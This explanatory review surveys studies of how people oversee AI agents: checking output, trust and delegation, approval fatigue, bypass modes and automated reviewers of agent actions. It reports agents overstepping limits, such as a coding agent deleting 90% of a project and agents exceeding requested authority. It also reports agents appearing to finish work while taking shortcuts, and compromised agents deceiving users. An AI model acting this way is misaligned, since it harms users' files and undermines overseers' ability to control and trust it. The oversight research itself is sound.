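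The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a check mark.

In *HANSEL* (2026), an interactive display of evidence helped people check a web agent's answers, but they still failed to correct about a third of the wrong ones. When the agent was wrong, people submitted a correct answer 67.9% of the time with the interactive display and 60.7% with an ordinary one. When the agent was right, the figures were 96.4% and 89.3%.

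### Watching an agent as it works

People can also supervise an agent during a task instead of checking the result afterward. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based arrangements, but people's success at intervening once such an action was visible didn't improve as much. An arrangement can therefore reduce mistakes without making people much better at stopping them. According to interviews and other qualitative evidence, people's interventions depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement.

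Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that people can avoid a problem without noticing it. They tested 22 people on 16 imitation websites, each with a manipulative design, such as a pre-checked consent box for sharing personal data. Participants completed half of the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause the recording or skip the task, and the researchers treated letting the recording play as approval.

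People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. (According to the paper's text, supervision helped with 14 designs, but its table shows 10.) However, people reported failing to notice a manipulative design slightly more often when supervising (66% of cases) than when working alone (59%).

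The agent was responsible for some of the success. In separate tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants also abandoned tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, which protected them even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation. Several people looked only at what the agent had selected, and one hadn't seen the other products. Counting avoided manipulations would therefore overstate how attentively participants supervised the agent.

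After the experiment with compromised agents, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who saw only a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed the deception. This rose to 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every response and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the task. The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing, which inflates these figures. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The benefit of stronger warnings is hard to measure precisely because the paper gives conflicting group sizes, with about 100 people per warning in the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

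People's self-descriptions poorly predicted who would notice. Of those who started with low confidence in their ability to spot problems, 8.9% noticed, compared with 8.0% of those with high confidence. People who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than those who said they checked less often.

People's opinion of the specific output was a better guide to whether they noticed a problem. Among those who judged it inconsistent with what they expected, 24.3% noticed something wrong, compared with 6.9% of the others. But this may be partly circular, because someone who has noticed a problem is likely to call the output inconsistent.

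### Signs that someone has found the defect

The recordings by Dissanayake and colleagues allow a closer comparison of signs that might reveal careful checking. The table gives averages for the silent-defect tasks.

| Recorded sign | Defect resolved | Defect unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
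| Self-rated confidence (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Average size of eye movements | 7.1° | 8.4° |

Spending more time had one of the clearest associations with success, though some of the extra time probably came after people found the defect, when they had to fix the code and test it again. Time is also a poor guide when the tasks differ. People spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the faulty billing code, where most succeeded, and 8.7 minutes on the faulty timetable code, where almost everyone failed. A company that flagged reviews shorter than seven minutes would flag many successful billing reviews and miss many failed timetable ones.

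People who resolved a defect also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. How fast they typed, how much they deleted and how far they moved the cursor didn't distinguish success from failure. Measuring engagement by visible activity could therefore miss the periods when people were doing their best checking. But a pause is ambiguous, since someone who isn't typing may be distracted.

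Thoroughness ratings were more useful than confidence ratings, mainly for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But a person who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who generally gave low ones. People also gave these ratings after the task, when those who had found a defect had good reason to think they had been thorough.

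Eye movements were harder to interpret. Eye trackers record fixations, in which the eye rests on one point, and saccades, the rapid movements between them. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) counts a fixation as a pause of more than 200 milliseconds and treats long saccades in code review as a sign that the reviewer is scanning broadly and may be skipping code.

Successful cases had shorter saccades on average, which fits this interpretation, and about 20 fewer fixations per minute. But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, the difference in saccades was no longer reliable, and people made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded than when they failed. People who are good at finding defects may generally move their eyes differently, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't show how any one person behaves when checking carefully. After further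 adjustments, the association between fixations and success was too uncertain to use.

The body measurements were even less informative. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to analyse. The watch's heart and breathing measures didn't reliably distinguish resolved defects from unresolved ones, or even correct code from faulty code. Signs of physical arousal gradually declined during the session, probably because people were getting used to the laboratory. Averaging these measurements over whole tasks could have hidden a brief reaction when someone spotted a fault.

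People's choice of tests indicated whether they would resolve the defect better than any of these signals did. They resolved it in 26 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence that could expose it, and in 2 of the 36 where they had not. But the researchers could recognise which tests could expose the defect only because they had planted it. A manager reading a developer's log might see a careful test of a cancelled charge and have no way of knowing that the developer should have tested a refund.

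## What people say about trust and control, compared with what they do

Many studies rely on ratings because asking people how they feel about an agent is much easier than recording their eye movements and test runs. But programmers who missed a hidden defect usually said they were confident in their code, and Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three permission designs, although they blocked quite different amounts of overreach.

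People use "trust" to mean several different things. Trust is an attitude, such as believing that an agent writes good emails. Intended delegation is a stated plan, such as saying that the agent may send the next email. Enacted delegation is handing over control, such as letting the agent send an email unread. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, point out that these do not always match. Someone may check a trusted system's work because the task matters to them, then, because they are tired or short of time, hand another task to a system they trust less.

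### High trust with checking

Chiatti and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an AI system and whether they would delegate a task to it, but did not test whether they actually would. The 56 participants came from Politecnico di Milano, and most studied computer science. Each watched seven videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after someone held a blanket. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Finally, they said whether they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully if they wanted a similar video summarised.

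The table shows their choices across all 392 trials.

| Trust rating | Reject help | Use with verification | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 32 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Participants gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 217 trials. In 172 of these (79.3%), they still kept control, verifying in 146 and rejecting help in 26. Even at the highest rating, they chose verification more often than full delegation. Checking doesn't necessarily mean distrust, since a person can think an answer is probably right and still check it because a mistake would be serious or because they will have to answer for it. Participants chose full delegation at a rating of 2 or below only three times.

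Trust still mattered a great deal. To measure its effect, the researchers compared each person's rating with that person's own average:

within-person trust = trust rating on this trial − the person's average rating

Suppose Ana's seven ratings are 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3, and Ben's are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Ana's average is 3 and Ben's is 1, so her 4 and his 2 both count as +1, even though his 2 equals her lowest rating. Comparing each rating with the person's own average helps separate the effect of trusting a particular answer more than usual from the general tendency of some people to trust more and delegate more readily.

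A one-point rise in a person's trust above their usual level multiplied their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation by 14.97 (95% confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rose less than fifteenfold. If Ana had a 10% chance of delegating fully at her usual level of trust, her odds would be 1 to 9. A one-point rise in trust would bring them to about 1.66 to 1, or a 62% chance. If she started at 1%, the same rise would bring her to 13%.

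The large odds ratio is compatible with widespread checking because "use with verification" covered a wide range of trust. The model's published estimates imply that trust would have to rise by about three points on a 0-to-4 scale to move someone from an even chance of rejecting help to an even chance of delegating fully. The odds ratio also doesn't prove that trust caused the choices, because participants rated their trust just before they chose, and some may have wanted their two answers to look consistent.

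Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, but their trust showed no matching trend. Each further task multiplied the odds of a stronger delegation choice by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), making the odds about 3.3 times as high on the seventh task as on the first. Participants may have learned the task, grown comfortable or become tired. If the pattern is real, it resembles approval fatigue.

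### Choices without consequences

The Milan participants never delegated anything. Their choices concerned a future task, required no effort and did not affect the next trial. Participants could say they would verify an answer without having to do it, so the study probably overstates how often they would check in practice. The future task also differed from the one they had just seen, and someone might trust a system to answer a multiple-choice question but not to summarize a whole video. A wrong answer about a blanket is also much less serious than a leaked invoice or a deleted archive.

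Researchers can ask people more specific questions about what they plan to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), each participant met three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, while the others matched only the decision or only the reasons. Participants then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult about a new task, allow to draft a message for review, or allow to act for them. Unlike a single trust rating, these questions separate wanting an adviser's advice from wanting it to act on one's behalf, but the answers are still only plans.

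Chiatti and colleagues propose studying enacted delegation through a trace that records how much of the task the person handed over, what they checked afterwards, and whether they took back control when something went wrong. In the earlier invoice example, the user hands over the reconciliation and the draft email. Opening report.csv would be part of the checking, and removing the raw rows before sending the email would count as taking back control. They argue for analysing these parts together, because someone who delegates a lot and catches a problem in time may oversee an agent better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing.

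Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or tested this system. Its hardest problem may be judging how well a user has checked the AI's work. In the programming experiment, people nearly always went beyond the automatic checks but still missed most of the silent defects. A trace would show that the user opened report.csv, but not whether they understood what the rows were. Researchers can also observe recovery only if something goes wrong, so they would probably need to plant faults. Chiatti and colleagues do suggest giving participants some incorrect AI answers.

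### Why students wanted the agent to ask about the email

The study of 20 students by Pochampally and colleagues came closer to real delegation because OpenClaw carried out the tasks. But the students didn't decide how much control to give it. The researchers assigned the tasks, and OpenClaw's design meant it sent the email without a preview. The study therefore measured how much the students trusted the agent and wanted control after the researchers had largely arranged the delegation.

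The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust in the agent was 0.70 to 0.85 points lower for the email than for the other tasks, while the wish to be asked for approval was 1.80 to 2.25 points higher. Lower trust may explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it. The email was also the only task where the wish to be asked scored higher than trust, but this means little because the two ratings measure different things.

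Pochampally and colleagues think the email stood out because the students couldn't take it back and another person would see it. High stakes alone don't seem to explain the difference. The researchers considered the assignment check the most serious task, since a student could submit the wrong version for a grade, yet students rated their wish to be asked lowest for that task. But the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, so the email was the only task in which the agent took the final step in dealing with someone else. Having the agent submit the assignment would have better tested whether stakes matter.

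### Regret about the output or about authority

Students mostly objected to the agent acting without their permission, not to what it wrote. All 20 complained about the unreviewed email, and 18 said they wanted a preview. Most considered the email adequate or good. One said it was risky to let the agent send it without checking, but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided."

The schedule task offers cleaner evidence because the output was useful and the unexpected action was harmless. The agent saved the schedule as a file in the student's folder, and 8 of the 20 students were surprised to find it there. One complained that the agent had created the file and hadn't mentioned it. The objection was partly about disclosure, and a notice afterward could have addressed that part without another approval prompt.

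The agent less clearly exceeded its authority with the email, since sending it was part of the assigned task. The student who had explicitly told the agent to send the email still wanted to review it, because they might have wanted to add or leave out some context. This concern involves both authority and output, since a preview lets the user correct the text as well as refuse permission.

Another weakness is that the researchers inferred regret instead of asking the students directly whether they regretted delegating the email. They counted a student as regretful if the student rated the output as successful but expressed discomfort about the agent acting without permission. Asking about the riskiest part of a task prompts people to name a risk, even if they would happily do the same again. The students also answered straight after each task, before any real consequences could change their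 minds.

A clearer measure would ask separately whether the email was good, whether the student would have approved it if asked, and whether the student wanted the agent to ask next time. A student who answered yes to all three would object to the agent being allowed to send the email unseen, but not to that email being sent. A student who would have refused permission has a stronger reason for regret.

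People who firmly want to be asked for approval may still not answer carefully. After the session, the students strongly agreed that they preferred to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5), and 13 of the 20 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. Yan's participants often approved kinds of action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

### Experts who adopted the agent's choices

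A person can also hand over control without an approval prompt. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to carry out a task. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts working with agents keep the important decisions for themselves.

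Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme. The work included four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of choosing whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

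KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, without the analysts knowing. The agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent supported, so analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen its option about 50% of the time. The agent's support raised an option's chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions. In an exploratory analysis, predictions of the final recommendation based on the four coin flips were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing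 the more common recommendation.

The analysts' own accounts would have revealed little of this. They mostly remembered their decisions accurately, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Participants who didn't mention the agent when justifying their choices may still have known that it influenced them. An analyst asked to justify measuring yield per hectare should give a statistical reason, and "the agent suggested it" isn't one. They may also have repeated the agent's arguments because they found them convincing. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake and may have been a sensible way to save time. People might resist more if one option were clearly wrong. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered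 their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Still, the trial shows a problem with using people's explanations as evidence of endorsement. Analysts might understand a choice, defend it well and stand by it later, but many of them would probably have defended the opposite choice if the agent had been randomly assigned to recommend it. Researchers can detect this influence by randomly varying what the agent recommends, but not by asking one analyst for reasons, however carefully.

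### What developers describe in interviews

Interviews can explain behaviour that logs leave ambiguous. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers described setting limits and instructions beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. They also watched the agent work, but rarely. The researchers suspect this was because developers had already broken large jobs into small ones that the agent finished quickly and that were easier to check afterwards.

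The table pairs some of the developers' accounts with the records that such behaviour would probably leave.

| Likely record | What a developer described |
|---|---|
| The developer approves the plan and later accepts the code | Reading the plan and the outcome, but not caring what the agent did in between |
| The developer stops the agent and starts again | Finding that a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so rewriting the prompt and restarting |
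| The developer opens every changed line | Reviewing code in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and finding that it "looked legit" |
| The settings stay at their defaults | Never having explored the options |
| The agent runs with few restrictions | Building a demonstration whose design didn't matter |

Without the developer's explanation, an analyst could misread each of these records. The Go review would look like especially careful oversight, although the developer admitted to being no judge of the language. Another participant, working with an unfamiliar software library, said they usually had to trust the model. This kind of trust comes from having no practical way to check, and in a log it looks the same as trust that an agent has earned.

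The interviews also show that some oversight happens before the first prompt. One developer kept updating a file of instructions for the agent and called it the most important asset. Another maintained a list of things the agent must never delete. If these measures work, the session will contain fewer interventions, so counting only interventions would give the most careful users the lowest scores. But the settings don't always reflect the user's decisions. One developer worked with an agent that a different team had set up, and didn't think their own team had chosen the model.

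Several developers used shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They judged the result by the quality of the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can inspect everything. That seems fair, but laboratory evidence shows that the shortcuts are risky. Silent defects pass the tests, and people who accepted a web agent's wrong answers often said its process looked reasonable. Two agents can also make the same mistake.

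These accounts have limits. The 17 developers mostly delegated small tasks, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents now take on much longer jobs, so going without live monitoring may be riskier than it was for these developers. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, which shaped the categories they found. Developers may describe habits they would like to have, or may not notice what influenced them, as the analysts' explanations suggest.

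Fieldwork can reveal some of what interviews miss. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers gave agents ordinary scientific tasks, then examined the results and the records of how the agents had produced them. Some agents appeared to have finished their tasks, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Users asked about their trust when the agent finished would probably have given a high rating, and a pause button would not have helped them if they saw no reason to press it.

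## Usage records and incident reports from deployed agents

Companies that run AI agents have records of millions of real sessions, in which people did their own work and could lose their own files. With that many sessions, the companies can count events too rare to turn up in a study of 100 people. But users choose their own settings and tasks, so a difference between groups using different settings may come from the people instead of the setting. The records also seldom show which approvals were mistakes or why people approved.

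In the trial with 50 analysts, for example, an ordinary log would have shown only that the analysts usually agreed with the agent, perhaps because it gave good advice. Anthropic needed random assignment to measure how much of this agreement the agent had caused.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. It concluded that many users probably click through permission prompts by reflex and examine plans more carefully.

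Another possibility is that plans deserve rejection more often than permission prompts do. A plan covers what the agent will do and how, while a prompt usually covers one step towards something the user has already requested. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real steps aren't independent, and a step in a plan isn't the same as a command, but the example shows that equally attentive people could produce both figures.

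Rejecting a plan may also express less disapproval than rejecting a command, because Claude Code users can ask to keep planning as an ordinary part of refining the plan. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts such requests as rejections. Wang and colleagues found that plans usually contain more information than prompts for single commands, which gives users more to base a decision on. Some people may read a command carefully and approve it because they see nothing to object to.

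Automated reviewers don't get bored or tired, so their approval rates are a useful comparison for those of human users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the actions that Codex asks to take outside its sandbox. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer at Cursor, which makes a coding agent of the same name, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and so allows about 96%. Claude Code's users approve 97%, which is between the two. The products send different actions for review, and the reviewers make mistakes, but approval rates this high can clearly occur without human fatigue.

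The evidence that people approve prompts reflexively therefore comes mostly from other sources, such as the experiment with 1,053 testers and the practitioners who admitted to approving by default. Anthropic could test its interpretation by adding a plan-like explanation to a random half of permission prompts. The explanation should make little difference if people are clicking without reading, but if they lack information, it should lead them to deny more of the commands that should be denied.

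Anthropic's figures suggest that the approval rate also rose, from 93% in March 2026 to 97% within five months. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Some cautious users may also have switched to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic introduced as an option in March. Anthropic doesn't explain the change or say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

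People who approve nearly every command can still object to the results. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The 46% figure is approximate because a language model classified the pushback, but it is far above the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users deny. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the versions users saved.

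### Turning the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Shell commands are text instructions to the computer that can do almost anything the user can.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone with a rule has a very broad one, or shares of the people with rules, in which case about half do.

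Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who always work without checks. A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

In some of those sessions, the developer may have deliberately chosen to skip the permission prompts. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent can do limited damage. A developer who follows this advice has good reason to skip the prompts. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran in such an environment.

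Another explanation is convenience, which Anthropic said in March was why many users wrote blanket rules. A person who wants an agent to work overnight has to set permissions beforehand, even if they are willing to answer prompts during the day. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings allowed Codex to start another Codex session with prompts turned off. Since these people worked at an AI company, ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

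There is also some evidence of fatigue. Anthropic says Gusto adopted the automated reviewer because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. This account comes from a product announcement, but it fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues.

A person can also turn off a safeguard for one task and forget what else it covers. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. This also allowed the agent to delete other files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

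Researchers could partly separate these motives by looking at when people change their settings. Fatigue should lead to changes after a long run of prompts, and convenience to changes just before a long unattended task. Researchers could also look at what people do when offered a better option. Anthropic now asks many users once whether they want to switch from a different default to the automated reviewer. Someone who keeps bypass mode after being asked has turned down an alternative that also involves few prompts, so fatigue is a weaker explanation for their choice. But some people will have dismissed the question without reading it.

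### Why auto-approval and interruptions can rise together

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

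Automatic approval and interruptions can both rise because a user whose agent acts without asking permission has no request to refuse and has to interrupt the agent to object. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

A change of settings alone probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Let *m* be the interruption rate with manual approval and *a* the rate with automatic approval. If experience doesn't change either rate, and both kinds of session have equally many turns, then:

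New users: 0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

Experienced users: 0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

Under this solution, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval (*a*) but only 1% without it (*m*). That gap seems too large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more often under the same settings. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

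Automatic approval and interruptions could both become more common because cautious users leave, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose there are 150 new users, of whom 120 are cautious and 30 are confident. The cautious users use automatic approval in 10% of sessions and interrupt 3% of turns, while the confident ones use it in 60% and interrupt 13%. The overall averages are 20% and 5%. If 100 cautious users then stop using the product, the averages for the remaining users are 40% and 9%, the same as in Anthropic's data.

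The real dropout may have been less extreme, but the most experienced users were certainly unusual. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They probably liked the product more than most users did, and their jobs may have given them more tasks suited to an agent.

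Anthropic's other data also suggest that human involvement depends on the task. On its public API, through which other companies build their own agents, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. A user who moves to harder projects might therefore approve fewer individual actions without trusting the agent more. The default setting matters too, because Claude Code started new users on manual approval, and people need time to discover and change their settings.

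The choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures track a workforce over time, whereas the interruption curve compares users with different amounts of experience. Interventions per session could fall because the agent improved, even if experienced users are still quicker than beginners to interrupt.

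In public logs of Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and that the rate stayed stable over time. The agent stopped to ask for clarification less often, in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The developers in the public logs had volunteered to publish their sessions and were mostly early adopters, so the difference may reflect who was in each sample.

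Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from other companies and classifies 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But it measures supervision as the percentage of a turn's time that involves a person. Ten minutes of attention would count as 50% of a 20-minute turn and 10% of a 100-minute turn, so long turns tend to look poorly supervised even if people give them as much attention. The records also don't show whether a person was stopping the agent or giving it more context.

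To find out whether experience changes people's behavior, researchers would need to compare each user's later sessions with their earlier ones on similar tasks. Randomly assigning new users to different default settings would show how much of the change comes from the product.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated reviewer using real sessions. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and only from accounts that allowed it to analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm scoring 7 or more out of 10 counted as serious, a level that includes deleting rows from a live company database.

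Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested, but the comparison can't establish which arrangement is safer.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its system flagged under each arrangement. Suppose each arrangement had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 of those with manual approval and 3,000 of those with the reviewer. The percentages would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the reviewer. If the system flagged equal numbers, the reviewer would be much safer. A system that flags attempted harm could easily add harmless sessions to the reviewer's flagged total, because the reviewer would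 have blocked some of the attempts.

Users also chose whether to approve commands themselves or let the model review them. Anthropic was already advising careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure in March, and users who followed this advice would have kept their most dangerous work under manual approval. Serious harm could then be more common under manual approval even if people reviewed commands better than the model did. Some users may also have given the model their longest and least predictable tasks, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

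In manual approval mode, unlike in the automated mode, a user's broadest rules still let commands run unchecked. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from commands nobody reviewed. The comparison is relevant to how people use the product, but it doesn't isolate the difference between human judgement and a model's.

Grading errors could also widen or narrow the gap if the model misinterpreted what the user had requested, or missed harm in one kind of session more often than in the other. Independent graders could check a sample of sessions without knowing which arrangement each used.

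An earlier test by Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge consent from a transcript. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but thought the user had authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one, a mistake researchers can also make when they interpret approval clicks.

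Researchers could make a stronger comparison by randomly assigning users' starting setting and counting serious harm across all sessions, including those the safety system never flagged. Some users would change the setting, but researchers could still compare the groups as originally assigned. A gradual rollout could provide this evidence without giving anyone less protection than they would otherwise have had.

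### Reports of damaged files

Incident reports can show in detail how approvals fail. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were issues posted on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The collection contains 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

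User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, a prompt hadn't given the user enough information; some reports involved both. Problems with the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168, again with overlap, so a harmful approval was often only one of several failures.

Some of the prompts would have been hard for anyone to judge. One report concerned the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. In another, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a long script and included an option to skip approval for commands that begin with "sed -i", which edit files directly. A user who chose that option just to change one word would have given the agent much broader permission.

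The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the total number of sessions is unknown. People also tend to report dramatic losses but not the bad commands they denied. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because it may have had more users, or users who were more likely to post about problems.

The 80 reports involving automatic approval, 28% of the collection, also do not show that it caused more harm than manual approval. If people used automatic approval in 28% of comparable sessions, we would expect this share even if it did not affect the risk. If they used it in only 5%, the reports would suggest a much higher risk, provided that people were equally likely to report harm under either arrangement.

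With ordinary session logs, researchers know the total number of sessions in which a problem could have occurred. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer's response showed that the agent had misunderstood or ignored what the developer wanted. In 90.5% of these episodes, the result was extra effort or lost trust, not irreversible damage. Permanent losses were much more common in the public reports of file damage, but much of this difference probably comes from how the cases reached the researchers.

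The session logs can undercount problems, because Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected in the conversation. A developer who quietly rewrote the agent's code, or never noticed that it was wrong, added nothing to the count. An agent could therefore appear worse with careful users than with careless ones. Severity was also difficult to judge, and the model that labelled the episodes matched the experts' severity rating only 64% of the time.

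### Records after automated review became the default

The August figures for prompts and plans come from a period when most people had to turn on automated review themselves. Since 28 September 2026, new interactive Claude Code sessions have used it on every plan unless the user or their organisation has chosen another setting, according to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026). In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other apps. Cursor has also made automated review the default for new users.

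A later rise in the use of automated review would therefore be weak evidence that people endorse it, because many users will never have changed the default setting. Use of manual approval was weak evidence of endorsement for the same reason when it was the default.

Automated review will also change which decisions reach people. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

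People would therefore have faced three decisions instead of 720, all about actions that a model had already rejected. If they refused half of such requests, their approval rate would be far below 97%, but they might be no more careful than before. Gomes and McPeak report that in about 7% of Cursor chats with automated review, the user is interrupted at least once. That figure counts chats, not actions, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures.

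Anthropic has proposed regular public reporting on its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor such measures. This access could help answer questions the August post leaves open, such as how many sessions the safety system flagged under each arrangement.

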